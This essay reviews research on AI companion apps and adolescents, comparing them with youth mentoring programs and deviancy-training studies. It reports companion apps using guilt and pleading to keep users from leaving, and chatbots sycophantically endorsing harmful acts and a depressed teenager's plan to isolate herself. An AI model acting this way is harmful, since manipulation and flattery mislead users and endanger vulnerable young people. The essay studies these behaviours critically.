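Some apps also discourage people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others appealed to the user's guilt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

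The sixth app, Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can let users leave. An outside check would be useful because De Freitas has a financial stake in Flourish and two of the researchers did the coding themselves. However, the two coders agreed almost perfectly, and a line such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" is hard to misread.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults (average age 42) chat for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average when the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, and 98 seconds when it said it wanted to say one more thing. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement better than enjoyment did. Many people were just being polite, and three-quarters of a sample of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go.

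Staying an extra minute or so is not dependence, and in another experiment the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app. The results also don't show that the companies planned these replies, since a model trained on romantic fiction might produce clingy characters without being told to. But the companies do earn money from time spent in the app. An adolescent who already feels responsible for other people's feelings may find a plea to stay harder to ignore than a 42-year-old paid to take part in a study. In a mentoring program, staff would soon step in if a mentor begged a child not to go home.

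Companion apps may be less habit-forming than ordinary games. De Freitas points out that in the follow-up to Guingrich and Graziano's trial of adults, the word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

### Early signs of problematic use

Fang and colleagues also measured problematic use, which is compulsive and harmful, and broader than emotional dependence. Researchers borrowed its signs from work on gambling, gaming and smartphones. The signs include thinking about the chatbot constantly, needing more of it for the same satisfaction, failing to cut down, losing interest in other activities, doing worse at school or work, and using it to escape a bad mood. Heavy use alone does not count, since a student may spend three hours a day with a chatbot because she is writing a thesis.

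*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) asked 114 US adults why they used AI, then measured their problematic use a year later. People who had wanted company or escape reported more problems, but so did people with practical motives. Those who used AI to manage their feelings or get through difficulties had the most problems, and such use seemed to explain much more of the link between motives and problems than how often people used AI.

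This suggests that a shift from using AI for homework to using it to manage feelings might be an earlier warning sign than a rise in hours. The evidence is thin, though. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the original scale for problematic use includes turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness, so people who use AI to manage their feelings would score higher almost by definition. Only seven participants scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the study mostly compared people with few problems to people with none. Older participants reported more problems than younger ones, but only three participants were under 26.

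*What Parents Can See* (2026) examined Reddit forums for teenagers and for parents. Attachment and dependence was the risk teenagers raised most often, about twice as often as displacement. Teenagers who wrote about displacement described AI taking the place of friends, parents and romantic partners, while parents mostly noticed that their children talked to them less. People who post about a problem on Reddit are not typical, so these figures can't show how common dependence is. But the posts suggest that parents may be poorly placed to notice when a chatbot is replacing a child's friends.

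### When there is nobody to displace

The main objection is that a chatbot can't displace someone who isn't there. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) begins with a teenager who turns to an AI companion at 2 a.m. about something she feels she can't tell anyone. Her friends are asleep, and without the chatbot she would probably lie awake or scroll through videos. Ha and her co-authors accept that AI may help adolescents who are rural, disabled or LGBTQ, or who have little access to counseling. Dunn, whose studies are among the most discouraging, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else.

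Some of the evidence fits this view. When Zhao and colleagues asked people who had given up AI how their social lives had changed, 42% described little or no change, so for them AI had probably not been replacing much company. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that AI companionship was associated with less loneliness, especially among people with few human ties, but that greater emotional dependence on the AI was associated with more. However, the survey measured people only once, and older adults have different prospects of making friends from a 14-year-old who shares a classroom with 30 other people.

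The objection is a good reason not to take a chatbot away from an isolated adolescent and offer nothing in its place. It is a weaker reason to expect no displacement, because isolation is rarely permanent. When a boy moves to a new town in August and has nobody to talk to, a chatbot displaces no one. By October a classmate may be inviting him to play football after school. If he goes home to the chatbot instead, it has started to displace time with people, even though he is using it as he did in August.

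## What happens when the relationship ends early

A young person who comes to rely on a mentor or a chatbot may lose that relationship, sometimes without warning. Losing their counselors might explain some of the harm to the Cambridge-Somerville boys, but that trial could not test the idea. Later mentoring studies examined early endings directly and found some evidence that they are harmful. Companies have since changed or withdrawn AI companions that many users were attached to, which allows a first comparison with mentoring.

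### Short matches in the 1990s trial

In *The Test of Time* (2002), Grossman and Rhodes grouped the 378 adolescents who had received a mentor in the 1991–93 Big Brothers Big Sisters trial by how long their matches lasted. They compared each group with adolescents who had no mentor, adjusting for starting scores and more than 20 background characteristics.

| Length of match | Share of matches | Significantly better than controls | Significantly worse |
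|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 6% | Nothing | Self-worth, confidence in schoolwork |
| 3 to 6 months | 13% | Relationship with parents, hitting people | Nothing |
| 6 to 12 months | 36% | Skipping school, drug use | Nothing |
| 12 months or more | 45% | Self-worth, feeling accepted by peers, confidence in schoolwork, valuing school, relationship with parents, drug use, drinking | Nothing |

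Young people whose matches lasted less than three months scored 2.2 points lower on self-worth than similar controls. Those whose matches lasted a year or more scored 0.8 points higher than controls, a much smaller difference.

But the lottery determined only who could get a mentor, not how long the mentor stayed, and troubled adolescents tended to lose theirs sooner. In any given month, a match was about 1.5 times as likely to break up if the adolescent had suffered abuse, and about twice as likely if the agency had been told that the adolescent was too dependent on adults. A boy who has been abused might exhaust his mentor's patience within weeks and think badly of himself a year later, but he might have felt that way even if the mentor had stayed. Adjusting for abuse helps, but a yes-or-no record doesn't show how badly it affected him.

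Grossman and Rhodes therefore compared outcomes again, using each match's predicted length instead of its actual length. They based the predictions on moves and household changes. A child who moved out of the agency's area or came to live with two parents could no longer take part, so some matches ended for reasons unrelated to how the pair got on. The longest matches still showed the most benefits. For matches under six months, the drop in self-worth was no longer significant, and the only significant difference was more drinking.

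However, the method barely predicted the length of short matches, which matter most here. The correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.02 among matches shorter than six months, compared with 0.36 among longer ones. The method also assumes that moving house or gaining a stepfather does not directly upset an adolescent, but either can.

Grossman and Rhodes reply that the original comparison is sound if mentors caused most of the early endings, but that is true only if the mentors left for reasons unrelated to the adolescents. They also note that the treatment and control groups were alike at the start, but this doesn't show that the adolescents with the shortest matches were like the controls. Only about 23 adolescents had matches that short. Harm from very short matches is plausible, but this study can't establish it.

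### A new mentor for a child who has lost one

When a match breaks up, an agency may find the child another mentor. *The Test of Time in School-Based Mentoring* (Grossman, Chan and colleagues, 2011) examined what happened next in the Big Brothers Big Sisters school-based trial. The trial had randomly assigned 1,139 children, with an average age of 11, to a mentor or a waiting list. At the end of the school year, teachers rated each child's schoolwork from 1 to 5.

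| What happened to the first match | Children | Total weeks of mentoring | Simple difference from controls | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still going | 364 | 23 | 0.14 (significant) | 0.47 (significant) |
| Ended, no new mentor | 106 | 17 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Ended, new mentor | 56 | 25 | 0.03 | −1.63 (significant) |

The children with a second mentor had the most weeks of mentoring but did not do best, so time with a mentor was not all that mattered. Grossman and colleagues suggest that a quick replacement leaves no time to make sense of the first loss, or draws attention to a loss the child would prefer to forget.

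Only the corrected figures support the claim that a new mentor made things worse. In the simple comparison, re-matched children did about as well as controls. The correction used differences between agencies in how often they kept matches together or found replacements. It assumes that the agencies did not differ in other ways that affected how much mentoring helped. But agencies with many re-matches may also have had less capable mentors, and the effect of weaker mentoring would then look like an effect of re-matching.

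The estimate is also so large that it is hard to believe. The re-matched children started with an average rating of 2.46, and a drop of 1.63 would take them to 0.83, below the lowest rating a teacher could give. Unless these children would otherwise have improved a great deal, the true effect must be smaller. The 95% interval, from −3.03 to −0.23, includes much smaller effects.

Losing a mentor without getting a replacement did no visible harm in this trial. These children were even less likely than controls to skip school, which Grossman and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps children take an ending less personally when they know the program follows the school year. The trial measured schoolwork and attendance, so it would have missed a child who felt rejected but kept up with homework.

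### Why matches close and how people say goodbye

*Prediction and Prevention of Premature Closures of Mentoring Relationships* (Keller and Spencer, 2017) followed 356 new matches at four Big Brothers Big Sisters agencies. About 31% closed before the end of the year that mentors had promised. Over the whole study, staff attributed 64% of closures to the mentor's side. Three reasons accounted for 75% of closures: lack of time, a move, and loss of contact with the agency.

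These official reasons may not always be the real ones. MENTOR (2026), a US organization that supports mentoring programs, cites earlier research in which unhappy mentors sometimes used unforeseen events as a cover story. Mentors who had said at the start that they wanted the match to last forever were more likely to see it close than those who had hoped for two to five years. Keller and Spencer suspect that these mentors had idealized mentoring and were more easily disappointed.

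Spencer, Keller and colleagues (2019) found in *How Youth Mentoring Relationships End and Why it Matters* that endings were more often unclear or confusing than deliberate. A girl might have to infer that her match was over because her mentor had stopped answering messages. For 129 matches that closed within 15 months, staff reported a final in-person meeting in only 26% of cases, and in 63% nobody had planned one.

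In *I Wished I Could Have Said Bye*, Keller, McCormack and colleagues (2025) asked mentees from all 151 of these early-ending matches how they felt. Of the 72 who answered, 31% were extremely disappointed and 42% somewhat disappointed, but 71% still had good memories of their mentor. More than half did not reply, and those who had stopped caring may have been less likely to do so.

Interviews suggest that a planned goodbye is better than silence. The National Mentoring Resource Center's *Support for Match Closure* describes a study in which mentees tended to be disappointed however the match ended, but abrupt or unfinished endings left stronger bad feelings and made some families reluctant to try another mentor. However, the center found only one study that tested whether support for ending a match works, and it measured mentors' opinions instead of how the children fared. The center rates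 the practice as having insufficient research.

### What this predicts for AI companions

The mentoring evidence suggests that suddenly losing an AI companion, or having it replaced by a different one, will hurt some young people. The harm should be greatest for those who were attached to it and those whom other people had already let down. The prediction about the second group is based on theory. Grossman and Rhodes argue that a child whose father stopped visiting may expect rejection, and so see a mentor's departure as proof that adults leave, but neither of their studies tested whether such children suffered more.

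The signs of harm appeared in the shortest matches, which is hard to explain if the pain comes from attachment. A match that ends after two years should then hurt more than one that ends after two months, when many mentees barely trust their mentor. Early endings may hurt mainly as rejection. A boy who has met his mentor four times has little to miss, but he may conclude that the mentor didn't like him. A mentee whose match ends after two years may feel it as a loss, but he has also had two years of benefits.

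A chatbot could cause either kind of hurt. If an app shuts down, the user loses the companion but has no reason to feel personally rejected. If an update makes the companion refuse a kind of conversation it used to allow, the user may feel rejected by it.

### Companions that changed or disappeared

The best-studied case is of the second kind. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

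In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts about Replika from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 afterward, and positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had hardly changed over the same weeks of 2022 and fell after a different Replika update. Posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). In a sample of this size, that would be an increase from about 4 posts to about 63.

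The reaction was therefore real and closely tied to the update, though it mixed grief with customers' anger at losing something they had paid for. Within two months of the update, the company restored the old version for people who had joined before the change. De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users, with an average age of 52, to imagine permanently losing various things. These users expected to mourn Replika (64 out of 100) more than a favorite app or game character, but less than a pet (75). They came from Replika's own online communities, so they were probably more attached than most users.

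Users can also become attached to general chatbots. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, an older, well-liked model, some users protested as if they had lost a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of that backlash, concludes from earlier research that users often experience such changes as bereavement rather than as routine software updates.

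The case closest to isolated adolescents is Character.AI. After a 14-year-old user died by suicide and the company faced legal and regulatory pressure, it announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some users called the ban "absolute hell". Such posts don't show how many of the adolescents who lost access were that upset, or for how long.

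Poonsiriwong and colleagues read roughly 800 posts from five forums about AI companions. Users who described their companion as a person tended to describe stronger grief. Users who thought they could get the old companion back often kept trying, for example by feeding saved conversations into a new chatbot. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Those who accepted that it was gone were more likely to move on, as were those who had ended the relationship themselves. But people who choose to leave are probably more ready to go, so this doesn't prove that choosing the ending makes it easier.

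Whole services have closed too. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users had about a week's notice, and some held digital funerals. Moxie, a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, faced closure when its maker ran out of money, and researchers found that the news distressed children and left parents to handle it. The Moxie findings are the most direct evidence about children, but a physical robot differs from an app, and these children were younger than adolescents.

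### Nineteen disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compares 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed, restricted or closed an AI companion. In 20 of them, users had no adequate notice, and in 22 the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations.

For 19 of these events, Do and colleagues had enough data to measure the reaction on Reddit. They analyzed 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, starting 90 days before each event and ending 14 days after it. Software classified whether each post expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of its grief-related words. The researchers used the first 90 days to predict each measure after the event, and adjusted for wider trends using three forums that the events should not have affected, about films,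 mental health and Amazon's Alexa. The effect of an event is the difference between the predicted and actual measures.

After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. If the software had flagged 100 of every 10,000 posts as suicidal before the event, it would flag about 111 afterward. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with an interval from 1% lower odds to 25% higher. Depression and loneliness showed no clear average rise.

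The type of event mattered more. Events that took away something users relied on to keep the relationship going, such as the companion itself or a kind of conversation, raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% and of loneliness by a further 35%, compared with events that did not. The odds that a post expressed loneliness also rose by a further 49% when the company gave no practical help than when it did. These comparisons fit the prediction that losing the relationship hurts more than losing convenience. But they involve only 19 events, and companies that offer help may differ in other ways from those that don't.

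Events that directly affected minors or people with health problems did not produce clearly stronger reactions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that vulnerable users suffer more, because there were few such events and, when a company restricts only minors, unaffected adults keep posting in the same forum and dilute the measured reaction. Do and colleagues also could not see which users had previously been let down by people, so that part of the prediction remains untested.

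Forum posts are good evidence of when a community reacted, because unrelated troubles are unlikely to have struck so many forums just as companies changed their products. They are much weaker evidence of how many people came to harm, because who posts, and how often, may change. The number of Replika posts roughly tripled after the update. Someone who was already depressed may have posted nothing in January and ten times in February, which would make the forum look more depressed even if no one had become more depressed.

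The software is another problem, because it was right only about 90% of the time in earlier tests. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts express suicidal thoughts and the software misjudges one post in ten. It will flag 90 of those 100, along with 990 of the other 9,900. With so many false alarms, a small change in vocabulary can look like a change in suicidal feeling, and people who have lost a companion often write about death and killing. For changes other than outright loss of access, Do and colleagues also included only events with a documented negative reaction, so ordinary updates probably upset people less than their average suggests. The posts don't reliably show anyone's age, so the results can't be attributed to adolescents specifically.

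An experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Do and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It ended people's immersive conversations with an AI either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced the feeling of loss, especially among people who were more attached. In the forum data, poor notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but expressions of depression rose faster after poor notice over the following days. Notice probably helps, but a week's warning doesn't give a lonely user anyone else to talk to.

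### A chatbot does not quit

Most mentoring matches close because the volunteer is too busy with work, moves to another city, or can't cope with the adolescent's problems. These reasons hardly apply to a chatbot, and an adolescent with such problems could talk to the same one for years. This is an advantage because the young people who most need a lasting relationship seem to be the ones whose mentors leave soonest.

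With an AI companion, the risk of an early ending comes from the company. Of the 30 events that Do and colleagues collected, 15 involved safety, regulation or other outside rules, 11 involved money or business decisions, and 5 involved product development, with one event counted twice. A company can limit free messages, and an adolescent without a credit card may have no way around the limit. It can also remove access to past conversations. The companion app Chai tried showing users only the last 14 days of their conversations, and users objected, saying they returned to older ones to pick up where they had left off.

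An update that keeps a companion's name but changes how it talks resembles re-matching a child with a new mentor, except that nobody tells the child about the change. The re-matching study suggests that such updates would cause problems, but its evidence is weak, and the AI data so far point the other way. Do and colleagues classified most changes to the underlying model as leaving the relationship intact, and reactions to events in this milder category were smaller than reactions to events that removed or restricted something.

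An app's closure also differs from a mentor's departure in scale, because it affects all of the app's users at once. After a mentor quits, a staff member at the program can call the child that week, but the company that might have helped an app's users may be closing too.

### When removing a companion also hurts

If an AI companion is dangerous for adolescents, it is wrong to leave them with it, but a ban like Character.AI's may hurt those who depend on it most. The lawsuit over the 14-year-old's death alleges that the product encouraged emotional dependency without adequate safeguards. Stronger dependency gives more reason to end the relationship but is also likely to make the ending more painful.

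Distress at losing a companion is not good evidence that the companion was helping, since people can also be miserable when they give up something harmful, such as cigarettes. In the trial where US adults gave up AI assistants for two weeks, they became slightly less lonely, although most had used AI for work and all knew they would get it back. The distress may also pass fairly quickly. In Do and colleagues' data, the rise in stress shrank by about 0.4% a day, and at that rate the initial 6% rise would disappear in roughly two weeks. But the rate is uncertain, the study stopped after 14 days, and a forum's average stress can return to normal while a few members are still in serious trouble.

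Delaying the shutdown of a harmful companion can also hurt its users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, adults grew more attached to a friendly AI over four weeks even as they enjoyed it less. If adolescents do the same, a company that keeps a harmful companion running to spare its users will probably make the eventual shutdown harder on them, and more users will go through it.

The case for removing a companion that is clearly harming adolescents is stronger than the case for keeping it, but the case for removing it overnight is much weaker unless the danger is immediate. A 15-year-old who has been telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts could lose her only outlet, and nobody at the company may know her well enough to call. Time limits like Character.AI's give such a user a few weeks to find someone else to talk to, but this helps only if an adult knows that she needs to. No study appears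 to have compared gradual and sudden removal among adolescents.

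## Approval of harmful behavior by peers and by chatbots

An AI companion can also do harm while the relationship is going well, by approving of things that other people would object to. Criminologists have studied such approval among teenage friends and in programs for troubled adolescents. Their research gives good reason to think that it encourages bad behavior, but it is less clear how often programs have done harm this way.

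### How friends reward rule-breaking

Suppose two 13-year-old boys are walking home from school. One talks about homework and then a football match, and the other barely responds. Then the first boy mentions that he took some headphones from a shop, and his friend laughs and asks how he got away with it. The next day he brings up stealing again, with a few more details. After some weeks they usually talk about stealing, and he has a reason to steal something else because he needs new stories to tell his friend.

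Psychologists call this deviancy training. It is one form of peer contagion, the spread of problem behavior among young people who spend time together. Deviancy training works because the approval depends on the topic. If the friend had laughed just as hard about the homework, the boy would have had no special reason to talk about stealing again.

*Intervention Groups for Adolescents With Conduct Problems* (Mager, Milich et al., 2005) describes how researchers filmed 206 pairs of teenage boys, all friends, talking for 25 minutes. Smiles and other signs of approval tended to follow ordinary talk among law-abiding pairs, but more often followed talk of breaking rules among delinquent pairs. Boys who rewarded each other for such talk at 13 or 14 were more likely to have started using drugs or alcohol two years later, and were more violent according to both their own reports and police records.

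But the boys had chosen their friends. According to the review *When Being Bad Feels Good*, well-behaved children tend to reject antisocial ones, who then seek each other out. A boy who was already heading for trouble may have picked a friend who found theft funny, and he might have become violent even without the friend's encouragement.

### Programs that bring troubled adolescents together

Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) argued in *When interventions harm* that programs can cause deviancy training by grouping troubled adolescents together. They relied on two randomized trials, including the Cambridge-Somerville study.

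The Adolescent Transitions Program taught high-risk adolescents, aged 12 on average, to manage their own behavior. Researchers randomly assigned families to a group for adolescents, a group for parents, both, or a set of materials to use at home. The program lasted 12 weeks and had a sample of 119, according to the American Psychological Association's *Group interventions for troubled adolescents* (1999). Adolescents who had attended the groups smoked more afterward, and their teachers reported more delinquency. *3-Year Iatrogenic Effects Associated With Aggregating High-Risk Adolescents* (Poulin, Dishion and Burraston, 2001) found that the program had contributed to increases in smoking and teacher-reported delinquency over three years.

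This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005) point out in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* that the difference in teachers' reports was only marginally significant after two and three years. Parents reported no significant difference in behavior after one year. Breath tests for smoking pointed in the same direction as the adolescents' own answers, but the difference could have been due to chance. Perhaps the groups changed how much adolescents boasted about smoking more than how much they smoked.

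In the Cambridge-Somerville program, boys whom counselors sent to summer camp once did no worse than their matched partners in the control group. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports that among boys who went more than once, bad outcomes outnumbered those of their partners by 10 to 1. Dishion and his co-authors suggested that the boys had spent their summers bragging to each other with little supervision.

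Camp may not explain that ratio, because the counselors chose who went and may have sent some boys again because they were getting into trouble. Dishion and his co-authors checked whether the campers had looked more likely to become delinquent before the program began, and found no significant difference (41% against 33%). But they compared all campers with all non-campers, and the boys who did badly were those who went more than once. Weiss and colleagues add that high-risk boys did not dominate the camps, and that researchers had found no harm at the end of the program or 5 to 10 years later, by which time any offending learned at camp should have shown.

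### Evidence against the group explanation

Weiss and colleagues pooled 66 studies of treatments for conduct problems. Treatments that put young people in groups improved behavior by an average of 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for the other treatments. They ran 18 tests for harm from grouping, such as whether groups made up only of antisocial youth did worse, and 17 did not support the idea.

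Most of these groups followed a structured program, such as practicing social skills, so the results provide little evidence about adolescents left to entertain each other. Weiss and colleagues also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make both kinds of treatment look better than they are. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that therapy groups generally do harm.

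Mager and colleagues tested the effect of grouping by randomly assigning 65 pupils with behavior problems, with an average age of 12.7, either to groups of similar pupils or to mixed groups in which well-behaved classmates outnumbered them two to one. All the groups learned to solve social problems over 9 to 12 weekly sessions. The researchers expected the mixed groups to do better, but the unmixed groups did. On a scale of problem behavior, parents' ratings fell from 22.4 to 15.0 for pupils in the unmixed groups and from 23.4 to 19.6 for those in the mixed groups. Six months later there was no clear difference between them.

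Pupils with behavior problems got more approval for misbehaving in mixed groups than in groups made up only of troubled pupils, and this partly accounted for their worse results in the mixed groups. The trial therefore supports the idea that approval matters, but contradicts the idea that grouping troubled pupils together increases it. However, only 25 pupils were in the unmixed groups, which were also smaller and so may have been easier to supervise.

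Mixed groups had better results in an earlier St. Louis experiment that Mager and colleagues also describe. It involved 701 boys aged 7 to 15, and each mixed group contained only one troubled boy, whereas Mager's usually contained several. The results may have differed because a lone troubled boy has nobody to impress with stories of misbehavior, while two or three, even if outnumbered, can become each other's audience.

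Some programs have done harm even when they paired each young person with one well-meaning adult. Weiss and colleagues describe a trial in which a juvenile court randomly assigned young offenders to a volunteer who befriended them, group counseling, tutoring or ordinary probation. Compared with those on ordinary probation, those given a volunteer or group counseling had more contact with the police, and those given a tutor reported more offenses. These were the only significant differences in 12 comparisons with ordinary probation. The volunteers had little training and met with program staff once a month. Nobody knows what they said to the young people.

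### Approval from an adult

Gottfredson's research suggests one way such an adult could do harm. Her team randomly assigned 447 pupils, aged 12 on average, at five middle schools to either an after-school program or a monthly recreational event. After a year, the program had made no difference to their conduct.

Observers also watched about 3,000 five-minute periods of the program. When a pupil was defiant or misbehaved, 55 to 57% of other pupils' responses rewarded the behavior during academic work and life-skills lessons, compared with 69 to 76% during recreation and other loosely organized activities. The lack of structure may have encouraged approval, but disruption may also have made some activities less structured.

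The most skilled group leader, who got on especially well with the pupils, sometimes laughed or smiled at their stories about drugs and crime. This happened mostly in drug prevention lessons, because they invited pupils to talk about drug use. At this leader's school, pupils in the program were more likely than the control group to think that risky and illegal behavior was common and acceptable among their peers (an effect size of 0.30). At the other schools there was almost no difference.

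Gottfredson warns that this finding could be a fluke or result from something else about the leader or the school. But it is the finding most relevant to AI companions, because the approval came from a liked and trusted helper. She also notes that all the research on deviancy training was correlational, and proposes an experiment in which some teachers could show approval freely while others learned to withhold it. This experiment is difficult with teachers, who can't fully control when they smile, but easy with a chatbot, which researchers can instruct to approve or disapprove.

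### What this predicts about chatbots

Like a delinquent friend, a chatbot can approve of what a boy says, and it can do so in private for as long as he keeps talking. But it can't do many of the other things that make such a friend dangerous, such as keep watch while the boy steals or make him popular at school.

Weiss and colleagues doubt that a weekly therapy group does much harm, because troubled adolescents already spend far more time with friends who break rules. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI companion that an isolated adolescent talks to every evening, because the companion may supply most of the approval he gets.

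The comparison between peers and chatbots is weakest on whether approval depends on the subject. A chatbot that flatters its users may praise an essay plan as warmly as a theft, and equal praise for both shouldn't favor theft. But a boy who tells a chatbot about a theft also talks to other people. If his mother would be furious and his classmates uncomfortable, only the chatbot would respond well to the subject, so he has a reason to keep bringing it up there.

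The mentoring and delinquency research therefore supports the prediction that a chatbot's approval should do most harm on subjects where the people around a user would object. An early sign of harm would be the user returning to the subject after the chatbot has approved. There is a hint of this in a study by Moore and colleagues, cited in *Characterizing the spiral*, in which conversations tended to be longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions, though this may be because a longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to endorse one.

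### Experiments on sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users, even when they are wrong or behaving badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 US participants whose average age was 38.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, those who got the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a 7-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

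In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, read an affirming or disapproving reply, and then wrote to the other person. About 50% of those who read an affirming reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a disapproving one. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

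These experiments show that approval can change how people judge their own behavior, but not that talking to a flattering chatbot is worse than talking to nobody, because the comparison group talked to a chatbot that disapproved. Perhaps the affirming chatbot changed little and the disapproving one persuaded people to apologize. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

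Two later studies used different comparisons. In one, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a flattering or a neutral AI. After one conversation, people who used the flattering AI did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. This suggests that disapproval from the comparison AI may account for part of Cheng and colleagues' result, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

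*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. The 1,500 participants stated which way they were leaning before making decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together with the chatbot than without it. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, this effect shrank, but people still did not move further apart than those with no chatbot.

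| Experiment | Participants | Flattering AI compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 US participants | A disapproving AI | Felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | 1,099 participants | A neutral AI | No more blame and no less perspective-taking |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,500 participants | No AI | Opposite choices moved closer together |

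Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot's arguments and discounted the flattery they had come to expect. That is plausible for investment decisions, where information helps, but less reassuring for a 14-year-old who wants to hear that he was right to hit someone. He isn't looking for information, and he may not discount the flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, less frequent AI users moved less from their first leaning. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had more influence on people who saw its source as objective. Robb and Mann found in a survey that 13- and 14-year-olds trusted AI companions' advice more than older adolescents did.

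A small experiment suggests that one conversation can have a lasting influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people judged moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The chatbot made their judgments stricter or more lenient, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Unlike a flattering chatbot, however, this one argued against the user's position instead of adopting it.

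None of these experiments studied adolescents specifically, and none measured later misbehavior. They come closer than the mentoring research to showing how approval affects people, but only in their judgments and choices shortly after a conversation or within a few weeks of it.

### How chatbots respond to harmful plans

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 AI models with answers that people had written online, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The models sided with the user in 51% of conflicts in which all or most Reddit commenters had blamed that person, and endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature. The human answers came from strangers, though, and a close friend might also have taken the user's side.

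*When the market asks no price* describes another test, which does not rely on Reddit's verdict but gives models both sides of the same conflict. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it was in the right.

Cheng and colleagues' study included GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy. They used the opening messages from their own decision tasks, so newer models might still behave differently when a user describes a fight or a theft.

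Competition may not make chatbots ever more flattering, because people seem to like some flattery but not want as much as possible. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one.

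In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025), a psychiatry researcher, posed as three troubled teenagers aged 14 to 16 and asked each of ten chatbots to support six bad ideas. The chatbots endorsed about a third of these proposals, 19 out of 60 by Clark's count, although the results table adds up to 20.

| Proposal | Chatbots that endorsed it, out of 10 |
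|---|---|
| Stay in one's room for a month, talking to no one but AI friends | 9 |
| Drop out of high school | 4 |
| Follow a plan that hinted at suicide | 3 |
| Date a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Bring a knife to school | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

The chatbots were good at rejecting drugs and weapons, which are easy to recognize as dangerous. They did worst on the plan that matters most for isolated adolescents, a depressed 15-year-old's wish to avoid all human contact for a month. Chatbots praised this as mature or strong, and some offered to help her persuade her parents. Withdrawal can sound like self-care, so a chatbot that has learned to reject obvious crimes may still approve of it.

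The two companion apps, Nomi and Replika, endorsed more of the ideas than the other chatbots. One likely reason is that companies tune companions to be supportive and users often come to them for validation, as *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* explains. But Clark alone chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and judged the replies. Clark also praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them for a clear answer, which may have produced more endorsements than an ordinary conversation would.

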